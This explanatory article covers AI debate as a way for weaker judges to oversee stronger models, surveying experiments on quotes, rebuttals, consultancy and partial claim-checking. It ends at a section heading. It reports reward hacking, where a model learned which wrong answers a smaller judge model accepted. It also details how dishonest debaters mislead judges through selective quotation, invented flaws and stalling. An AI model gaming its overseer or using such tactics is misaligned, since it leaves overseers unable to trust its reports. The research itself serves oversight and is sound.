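# Strategies of debaters in AI debate, and which of them help a judge find the truth

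## The debate game and the moves it allows

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, knows less than either debater and picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. The game is zero-sum, and a debater earns reward only by winning. The hope is that this training teaches a system to tell the truth, because an opponent can expose a lie.

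Debate is meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In RLHF, people rate the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. This works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Once they cannot, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback on work beyond the supervisor's own ability, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat debate as one candidate solution. A small version of the problem already appears when a weaker AI model does the rating. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a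 Google model on mathematics problems using a smaller model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning which wrong answers the smaller model would accept.

Irving and colleagues introduce debate by considering progressively harder tasks. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others on sight without being able to demonstrate them, such as a simulated robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to spot, but a second system could point them out. The second system may also be wrong, so the first needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until the person has enough information to decide. They compare debate to the board game Go. A player much weaker than the program AlphaZero can't tell whether a move it recommends is good, but even a novice can let two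 copies of AlphaZero play the game to the end and count the score.

### The rules

In the original version, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks as winner whoever gave the most true and useful information. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, to test whether a debater arguing for the truth can beat an opponent arguing against it. The debater with the correct answer is called honest and the other dishonest, whatever either believes.

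Michael and colleagues ran the game with people in all the roles, most of them university debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Both sides wrote their opening statements at the same time and then spoke in turn. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the system marked as genuine. After each round, the judge assigned a probability to each answer and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more.

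When debaters alternate, the second speaker can answer what the first has just said, while the first has to wait a round to reply. When they speak simultaneously, each sees only the earlier rounds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose simultaneous turns in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* because earlier work had found that alternation can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

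Some recent work uses a lopsided form of the game, in which one model proposes an answer and another, the critic, assesses it. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the answer if it finds nothing wrong, so both sides can win or lose together and the game is no longer zero-sum.

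### Consultancy

To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, a baseline introduced by Michael and colleagues. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can question the consultant but hears nobody else. The usual measure in this field is judge accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, it was 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time.

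Consultancy is a deliberately harsh stand-in for RLHF because the consultant argues for the wrong answer on half the questions, which an ordinary assistant does not do. Elasky and colleagues think this can make debate look better than it is. In their fairer "open" version, the consultant defends whatever answer it came up with. Compared with open consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Debate can also be compared with a judge answering alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Debate also beat the unaided judge on reading tasks where the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

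Recent results with human judges are encouraging. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no such consistent gain.

All these figures are for whole debates, so we can't tell from a 10-point gap which of the things the debaters did widened it and which narrowed it. But a designer who wants a better debate can only write rules about specific things debaters do, such as how much they may quote or how long they may speak.

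### What a debater can do in a turn

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), an argument can consist of anything. The paper lists four kinds of moves a debater can make in its turn: giving reasons for an answer, rebutting the other side's reasons, pointing out subtleties the judge might miss, and pointing out biases that might mislead the judge.

All four moves help the judge as described, but a debater who may say anything can also misuse them. A debater can give a false reason, misstate the argument being rebutted, present a trivial detail as the overlooked subtlety that decides the case, or accuse the judge of bias when the judge was right. A debater who convinces the judge gets the same reward either way.

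The expectation that the bad versions of these moves will not win debates rests on a hypothesis. Irving and Askell hope that optimal play, which means giving the argument the judge finds most convincing, results in true and useful answers. The 2018 paper rests on a closely related claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Play is optimal in the game-theoretic sense when neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turn the hypothesis into a property that a debate design may or may not have. They call a design ε-truth-promoting if optimal play keeps the error of the outcome at or below ε, and truth-promoting if that error is zero.

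For an idealised judge there is a proof. Let the judge *H* be a fast algorithm that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. If Alice makes one statement *x*, hoping for a yes, and Bob makes one reply *y*, hoping for a no, Alice wins under best play exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play before a suitable judge settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who merely checks a single system's answer reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify once found.

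They offer this only as an analogy. Real debaters cannot search every reply, and real judges are people, whose weaknesses debate might amplify along with their strengths. Buhl and colleagues add that training has to get close to optimal play, and that a debater must not be able to win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and Askell illustrate the game with an AI assistant that helps people choose holidays. The judge is the traveller, who knows her own tastes but not much about the destinations. Red and Blue start with bare answers: Red says she should go to Alaska, and Blue says Bali. Suppose she leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Red then tells her that her passport won't arrive in time. This is a subtlety she had missed (it is also a reason against Bali; the four kinds overlap), and now Alaska looks right. Blue rebuts this by saying that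 the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The rebuttal is good because it accepts that she has no passport yet and explains how she could still get one in time. Red has no reply and loses.

The traveller's opinion has gone from Bali to Alaska and back. For this reason, Irving and colleagues, who used an earlier form of this example, end the debate when a debater resigns because it sees no statement that would still change the judge's mind. The debate doesn't stop just because the judge feels certain, since she may have felt certain before anyone mentioned passports. Under their rules, a debater also loses if it switches answers partway through. If Red abandons Alaska and proposes Hawaii, Blue wins, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

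In another version of the same debate, Red might begin with a reason against Bali, that it is far too hot. Blue rebuts this by saying that the traveller would rather be too hot than too cold. Red then offers a reason for Alaska, that its summers are pleasantly warm, and Blue rebuts it by pointing out that it is January. Red loses this version too, arguably by more. Neither version contains a move of the fourth kind, such as, perhaps, Red warning the traveller that Bali appeals to her mainly because she saw an advertisement for it that morning.

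Sometimes one reason is enough to settle a debate. In a 2018 talk, Askell imagined two systems advising someone on which bicycle to buy. One says that the red road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. If the buyer cares more about hills than about everything else, including the $100 she would save on the other bike, the opponent has no true reply that would help its case and should concede.

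The possible points and counterpoints about Alaska and Bali form a tree, with a branch for each thing a debater might say next. The correct answer depends on the whole tree, but the judge reads only one path through it. She can still learn about the rest because the debaters chose that path. If Red is good at predicting which arguments will win and chose the passport argument, then the arguments about heat and jet lag were probably no better. If the passport argument fails, that is evidence against the other two. Irving and colleagues make the same point about Go, where one game between two professionals is evidence about which opening moves were best, even though the players left nearly all the possible continuations unplayed.

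The strength of this evidence depends on Red's skill. Suppose Red has ten lines available and exactly one would win. If Red picks at random, it will miss that line nine times in ten, so a loss is very weak evidence about the other nine lines. A player who always finds a winning line when there is one would have won here, so when such a player loses, there was no winning line. The debaters also need to be roughly matched, or the stronger one may win with a lie that the weaker one cannot refute.

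### Truth advantage

The hypothesis concerns whole strategies. A simpler question is whether a single move helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one. The baseline is the judge's accuracy when neither debater uses the move. Let *h* be the number of percentage points by which accuracy rises above the baseline when only the honest debater uses the move, and *d* the number by which it falls below the baseline when only the dishonest debater does. The move's truth advantage is *h* − *d*.

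Here are two invented moves, in debates where the judge would otherwise be right 60% of the time.

| Move | Neither side uses it | Honest side only | Dishonest side only | Both sides | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 15, *d* = 5 | 60% | 75% | 55% | 70% | +10 |
| *h* = 10, *d* = 10 | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0 |

A debater trying to win has no reason to prefer either move. If it argues the correct side half the time, each move raises its chance of winning by 10 points on average, which is half of *h* + *d*. But only the first move helps the judge. The column in which both sides use the move matters most, because both debaters will normally have learned the same tricks, especially when a model trains against copies of itself.

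That column assumes that the two effects add, but they often won't add exactly. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a judge who is right 95% of the time cannot gain 15 points. Moves also interact. A rebuttal has more effect when the other side has just given a bad reason, and two long-winded debaters may tire the judge more than the separate effects would suggest. *h* − *d* is therefore a first estimate, and a direct measurement with both sides using the move is better where one exists.

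Few experiments report *h* and *d* separately. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) come close in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They gave the same rhetorical devices sometimes to the side with the true answer and sometimes to the side with the false one, and judges moved 8.6 points on average towards the side using them. That figure corresponds to the average of *h* and *d*, so it measures how much the devices sway people but not the difference between *h* and *d*.

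Both numbers also depend on who is debating. Irving and Askell warn that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. People may lie poorly because they lack practice or dislike lying, which makes *d* too low. GPT-4 also argued poorly for wrong answers in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was the dishonest consultant, against 60% when the dishonest consultant was human. Testing only GPT-4 would have suggested that arguing for a falsehood hardly works. Training searches for whatever wins, so the version of a move that matters is the one a debater uses after a great deal of practice.

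Greater skill at debating need not favour the dishonest side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) optimised models to persuade the judge. This helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer. In debate, however, models were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger models. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human debaters on both sides could have improved. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters never found.

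## Giving reasons and quoting evidence

A debater gives a reason by picking some of the facts it knows and explaining why they favour its answer. The judge can check whether a quotation is in the source and whether the conclusion follows from it. But the judge can't see the facts the debater left out, and has to guess whether they would favour the same answer.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about a science-fiction story in which an alien ship is carrying a group of humans. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers arguing for the two answers quoted the same line, in which the ship begs a man named Kane not to hurt himself because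 its masters would be displeased. The writer arguing for the wrong answer explained that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged.

Both quotes are genuine. A good advocate can usually find a reason of this sort for either answer, so an uncontested reason is weak evidence. It helps the judge only to the extent that such reasons are easier to find for correct answers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an advocate can find a plausible supporting passage for 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. A judge who thought two answers equally likely and then sees such a passage for one of them should raise that answer's probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If the advocate could find a passage for only 20% of wrong answers, the judge should raise it to 83%. A more skilful advocate can find passages for more of the wrong answers, so the same reason is weaker evidence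 when it comes from them.

People seem to have trouble telling true reasons from false ones on subjects they are unsure about. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with people, language models were equally persuasive for truths and falsehoods when the person had little confidence to begin with. Falsehoods did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. This offers limited protection, because people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The finding matters for debate because the judge normally doesn't know the answer.

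### The first experiments

Most experiments on reasons and quotes use QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge either can't read it or doesn't have time to.

The earliest of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave each side a single turn. Fourteen experienced writers produced 2,944 arguments about 112 stories, half of them for correct answers and half for wrong ones. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. No writer saw the opposing argument. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents whenever a judge accepted their argument for a correct answer, and 50 cents for a wrong one, because arguing for a wrong answer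 is harder.

Snippets quoted from the story helped judges, but adding the writers' arguments explaining them did not. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some had only the story, some also had both sides' snippets, and some had the story, the snippets and the arguments. On about half of the questions, both hurried and unhurried readers had previously found the wrong answer tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the snippets, and 71.7% with the snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

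Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had chosen to ignore the arguments, some after finding the arguments misleading. Each additional snippet quoted for an answer also raised its chance of being chosen by 4.2 percentage points, which is a reason to limit how much each side may quote.

The two arguments in this study were independent of each other, so the researchers wondered whether debate needs a reply to work. In the two-turn study, ten professional writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment and could abstain. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. They were right 72.8% of the time with arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Their errors rose to about 20%. None of these differences was statistically reliable. When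 Parrish and colleagues changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were 75% sure, the error rate was about 13% with or without arguments.

A more likely explanation than poor writing is that the judges could search the story themselves. They were already right about three times in four, and the arguments took up time they could have spent reading the story. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation because the researchers graded a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7.

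### Hiding the story

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges had unlimited time but could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. On average, the debaters had revealed 3.5% of the story by the end. The 19 participants took part in 413 sessions. Of these, 154 were debates and 96 were consultancies with people in every role, and judges reached 84% accuracy in those debates and 74% in those consultancies. The researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer.

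In 38% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a mistaken intuition of the judge's. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other, and in 8% the judge ended it immediately after changing sides. Requiring judges to hear one more round would address both of these last two errors. The percentages come from only about two dozen debates, and one debate could contain several errors.

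*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* replaced the human debaters with models. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. To make it more persuasive, the researchers had it write 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. A consultant had 300 words per turn, so that debate and consultancy transcripts were equally long. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% in a separate test with no help. Models acting as judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% respectively.

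Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why their result differed from the two failures of 2022. Their judge could not read the story, could ask the debaters questions, and could extend the debate for as long as it was useful. The later experiments point to the first reason. With model debaters, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used debaters trained by reinforcement learning, also found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. Debaters' reasons and quotes therefore seem to help mainly by giving judges information they can't get any other way.

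### What an unopposed case is worth

These experiments can also be used to estimate the truth advantage of an unopposed case, *h* − *d*, where *h* is how much an honest consultant raises the judge's accuracy and *d* is how much a dishonest one lowers it. Let *b* be the judge's accuracy with no help, and *c* the accuracy in consultancy. The consultant is honest half of the time, so *c* = *b* + (*h* − *d*)/2, and the truth advantage is 2(*c* − *b*).

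| Debaters and consultants | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Truth advantage of an unopposed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% | +60 |
| People, 2023 | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | +48 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | +36 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | +12 |

The figures are rough. Nobody measured unaided accuracy in the 2023 experiment, but almost all the judges, who could not see the story, began close to 50%. In the 2024 experiment, the people who answered without help were given different questions.

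The consultants in these experiments had to support their claims with quotes that a program had checked, and they had to answer questions. These requirements may explain the large truth advantages of 36 to 60 points. Without them, the advantage may be close to zero, which would fit the argument that an advocate can find a reason for anything. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy barely changed people's accuracy.

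The advantage also shrinks as the advocates improve. In 2023, judges did better with GPT-4 as the consultant than with people, who were more skilled at defending wrong answers. But in debate, judges did better with people (84%) than with GPT-4 (78%). For models trained to persuade, the lower figures in the last column are probably a better guide than the higher ones.

Adding an opponent helps model judges more than the sum of two separate cases would predict. If *h* and *d* simply added, debate should have brought the judges to 48 + 12 = 60%, but it brought them to 76%. One reason may be that a judge who has both cases can compare them, even if neither debater replies to the other. In the study with trained debaters, judges also read two consultants, one for each answer, who did not respond to each other. On easier questions, judges were right 82.2% of the time with two consultants, 82.5%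 with debate and 73.5% with one consultant. On harder questions, the figures were 62.0%, 65.7% and 56.7%. Most of the improvement came from the second case, and a smaller part came from the exchange between the debaters, mainly on the harder questions.

### Selective quotation and the counter-quote

A dishonest advocate with a source the judge cannot see can mislead by quoting the passages that suit its answer and omitting the rest, without inventing anything. In both studies, when human judges accepted a consultant's wrong answer, it was most often because they had failed to get the decisive evidence out of the consultant. This happened in 52% of the mistaken consultancies in Michael and colleagues' study and 74% of those in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

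Questioning the consultant sometimes worked, but often the judge learned nothing from it. When a judge asks for contrary evidence and the consultant produces none, the judge cannot tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it.

An opponent who has read the same source can supply the missing passage. In the story about the alien ship, the writer attacking the bounty-hunter answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's explanation: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." An advocate for the bounty-hunter answer would not have quoted that line. The opponent doesn't have to wait for a rebuttal to quote such a passage. It is often the best evidence for their side, so they will include it in their opening statement. This may be why a single round is often enough.

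The dishonest debater can use counter-quotes too. In the same debate, the writer attacking the correct answer quoted a phrase about rabbits in a snare to suggest that the ship was a trap. The honest debater has an advantage only if the source contains more and better evidence against the wrong answer than against the right one. This is usually true for questions with a definite answer in the text, but the rules of debate don't guarantee it.

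An opponent's failure to produce a counter-quote is also evidence. Suppose the story contains a passage refuting every wrong answer but none refuting a correct one, and a debater finds the passage 80% of the time when it exists. Then every correct answer will go unrefuted, and so will 20% of wrong answers. A judge who was undecided should therefore give an unrefuted answer a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83%. If debaters find the passage only half the time, the probability drops to 67%.

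Human debaters in the 2023 experiment quoted less than consultants, using 362 characters of new quotes per round compared with 402. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants have to show evidence for everything because judges distrust them, while a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent doesn't challenge it.

The honest debater therefore needs to be very good at searching the source. In the 2024 study, it chose its quotes badly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. It often failed to use a passage in the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved an opponent's claim. It also tended to repeat quotes from earlier rounds. GPT-4 did this too in 2023, when 35% of the material it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. These are failures of skill, so better models should make fewer of them, but the dishonest debater will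 presumably also get better at choosing what to quote.

Some truths are hard to establish with quotes, however good the debater is. In 26% of the debates that went wrong in 2024, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. Michael and colleagues raise a harder case, in which an expert's knowledge comes from patterns across many examples. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be right about a diagnosis but unable to point to any single fact that shows it. A dishonest debater who can cite a fact would then seem to have the stronger case.

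### What a verified quote proves

In the 2024 study, debaters marked their quotes, and a program checked them against the story. It labelled exact matches as verified and all other quotes as unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes anyway. More persuasive debaters quoted longer verified passages and were less likely to make quotes up. When the researchers asked the human judges how they decided, 81% of those who answered said they relied mostly on the quotes.

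The researchers tested how much the quotes contributed by running three versions of the debates, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater could lie about the story more easily. They were most accurate with quotes alone. Letting debaters comment on the quotes made the dishonest side more persuasive and lowered accuracy.

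This agrees with the one-turn study of 2022, where snippets helped people and arguments added nothing. The two results suggest that most of the truth advantage in these debates comes from the quotes. A debater arguing for a wrong answer has to draw on a text that mostly doesn't support that answer, and commentary lets the debater explain the mismatch away.

This does not mean that debaters should only quote. Both experiments asked about events in a short story, where the relevant sentences need little explanation. A judge who must decide whether a proof is correct or a drug is safe also needs an explanation of what the evidence means. The researchers kept the commentary in their main experiment because human judges find it more natural to read.

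The label on a verified quote also shows only that the words are in the story. The character speaking may still be lying, or the next paragraph may reverse the meaning, and only the opponent has a motive to mention it. The label is useful because the judge would otherwise have to take the debater's word that the quote is real, and checking this takes little effort and works the same way for both sides.

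Without any such check, a debater could invent a different story in which its own answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. This is why *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* limits its conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models debate questions about a picture before a judge who cannot see it, and a fluent description of something that isn't in the picture can mislead that judge. Other subjects would need other checks, such as running disputed code or citing experimental data in an argument about physics.

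### When nothing is hidden

If reasons and quotes help mainly by giving the judge new information, they should help less when the judge already has that information. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read the source text. In the other six, the judge and debaters had the same material. Those six sets covered college-level knowledge, difficult science, logic puzzles, questions that invite false answers, mathematics and coding, and problems that include images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated itself, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

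When the text was hidden, debate improved the accuracy of every judge except Gemma 7B over answering alone. When nothing was hidden, the results for text questions depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No reliable difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The researchers regard the two judges of intermediate strength as the fairest test, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. There was a modest gain with one of these two judges and no reliable difference with the other. There was no reliable difference on the image questions either.

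Other models show a similar lower limit on the judge's ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics once the judge was above a certain level. An earlier version of the paper advises checking whether the judge uses a criticism as a prompt to verify something or just accepts it as testimony. When nothing is hidden, the judge can verify claims, so an argument can still help by showing where to look. A judge who treats arguments as testimony doesn't get this benefit and is exposed to both sides' rhetoric.

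Another explanation Kenton and colleagues offer is that developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates. They suggest training judges for the task. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to lower their accuracy. The researchers suspect that weaker judges followed their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

Overall accuracy may also understate the benefit of debate here. In one comparison, the researchers looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. On the text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was correct 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with a lone consultant would score 84% and never catch a mistake. Judges were about as likely to be convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. When the model faced an opponent, it convinced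 judges less often in both cases, but the drop was much larger when it was wrong. If a judge's verdicts are used as a training signal, catching those errors matters more than agreeing with answers that were already right.

All of these are free-form debates, in which debaters write ordinary prose and the judge reads the whole exchange. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

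Every judge in the 2024 study, including the weakest, was most accurate when it could read the article itself. Debate with the article hidden from the judge came second. Debaters' quotes are useful when the source is too long or too technical for the judge to use directly, as would normally be the case when a person oversees a system that has read far more than they have.

### Checking only a few claims

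In a small 2026 experiment, judges unexpectedly did worse when they could check some, but not all, of the debaters' claims than when they could check none.

Two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about three fictional continents three times. Each debater had a page-long description of the continent, which the judge could not see. The judge could ask another copy of the model, a limited number of times, whether the description supported a particular assertion. The reply was "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was the same 70B model, and the other was a much smaller 8B version. The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

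| Queries allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges' error rates were 7.5 percentage points higher with two queries than with none. Some of the smaller differences for the 8B judge could easily be chance, and the result for 20 queries comes from only 39 debates. But the larger judge's error rate more than quadrupled after a single query, which is hard to attribute to chance.

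Most of the larger judge's new mistakes came from misleading replies. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but contained nothing about a dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed". Instead the reply was "no", and the honest debater lost credibility for a claim that was essentially right.

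The smaller judge mostly made a different mistake. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, had it confirmed, and took this as support for the debater's conclusion. Suppose the question is whether a blockade strengthened a country's economy overall. The dishonest debater says that the country lost its supply of tin, and the check confirms this. The economy may still have become stronger overall, as one did in the experiment because the country learned to smelt iron. Both sides in a debate can make true statements, so confirming one of them is weak evidence about who is right.

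One limit of the experiment is that the larger judge was right 98% of the time with no queries, so checking could hardly improve its accuracy. The dishonest debaters may also have been too cautious. In a sample debate, the dishonest side accepted its opponent's main facts and disputed only their importance, though it could have invented facts. A few checks might be much more valuable against a debater who did invent them.

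The result is also compatible with the benefit of verified quotes. A quote checker tests every quote from both sides for an exact match, and it almost never errs. In this experiment, the judges picked one or two paraphrased claims to test, often from one side only, and their checker could misread the question. A more reliable design would check the main claims of both debaters and show the judge the relevant passage along with the verdict. The judge could then see that the text recorded a payment but no dispute.

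## Rebutting the opponent

When a judge can't check a claim, she depends on the other debater to show what is wrong with it. Debate works only if refuting a false claim is easier than defending it, which Irving and colleagues make the central claim of their method. They don't assume that this always holds, and experiments have to show whether it does for a given kind of question and judge.

### What a refutation needs

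A rebuttal defeats a wrong answer only if the case for that answer contains a flaw, the opponent finds it, and the judge recognises it even when the first debater denies it. Suppose (the figures are illustrative) that every wrong answer has a flaw, that opponents find it 80% of the time, and that judges accept a genuine flaw 90% of the time. Rebuttal then defeats 72% of wrong answers. Opponents will also attack correct answers by inventing flaws. If judges fall for an invented flaw 20% of the time, rebuttal defeats 20% of correct answers. Rebuttal favours the honest debater as long as it defeats a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

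Any of these steps can fail. Some arguments are so long that nobody can locate the flaw, and a weak opponent may miss an obvious one. Irving and colleagues also wonder whether any rebuttal would work against a falsehood that the judge already believes.

"AI Safety via Debate" argues that lying is hard because a lie has to fit with everything else the judge can find out. In one of its examples, two debaters describe a photograph that only they can see. The honest debater says that it shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The dishonest debater, who has to claim it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each denial commits the liar to further claims, and the honest debater can attack the weakest one. The researchers played this game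 informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

"AI safety via debate" also describes a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of the games. This rose to 88.9% when the dishonest debater had to name its false digit at the start, because a debater that can still change its answer is harder to refute. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, so the experiment tested only whether they could mislead the judge by choosing which ones to show.

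A debater who expects to lose may also try to delay the refutation. Even the very simple debates in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* create incentives to stall or to confuse the judge.

### One flaw is enough

Under the 2018 rules, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. In competitive debating, speakers lose credit for arguments they leave unanswered, so some talk extremely fast to make more arguments than the other side has time to answer. Under the one-flaw rule, every extra argument is a risk. If each argument has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% with two arguments and about 40% with ten.

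The rule exists so that a debate can follow a single path. The opponent picks the point it considers weakest, and both sides then argue about that point alone.

Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this unintuitive. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. Judges would therefore need explicit instructions.

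The rule also works badly for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. The case that a painting is a forgery might rest on an unusual pigment, an odd signature and a gap in the sales records, none of which proves much alone. An opponent could "refute" the case by showing that genuine paintings sometimes have odd signatures. The proposed remedy is to make debaters say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Irving and colleagues want this tested in experiments before anyone relies on it, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

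They also suggest that judges punish a debater whose statement the opponent shows to be misleading, even if the debate leaves the original question unanswered. Suppose Blue recommends Bali to a traveller and quotes a hotel price that leaves out compulsory fees. If Red points this out, Blue can lose even though Bali was the better holiday. The verdict is then a poor guide to where she should go, but it gives Blue a reason not to mislead her next time.

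Choosing how heavily to penalise an exposed flaw is difficult. Irving and colleagues expect debaters' behaviour to depend critically on how much the judge values a better argument compared with an exposed flaw. Debaters benefit from misleading statements if the penalty is too light, but if it is too heavy, they may do better by looking for their opponent's small mistakes than by explaining the answer.

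### Critiques written by models

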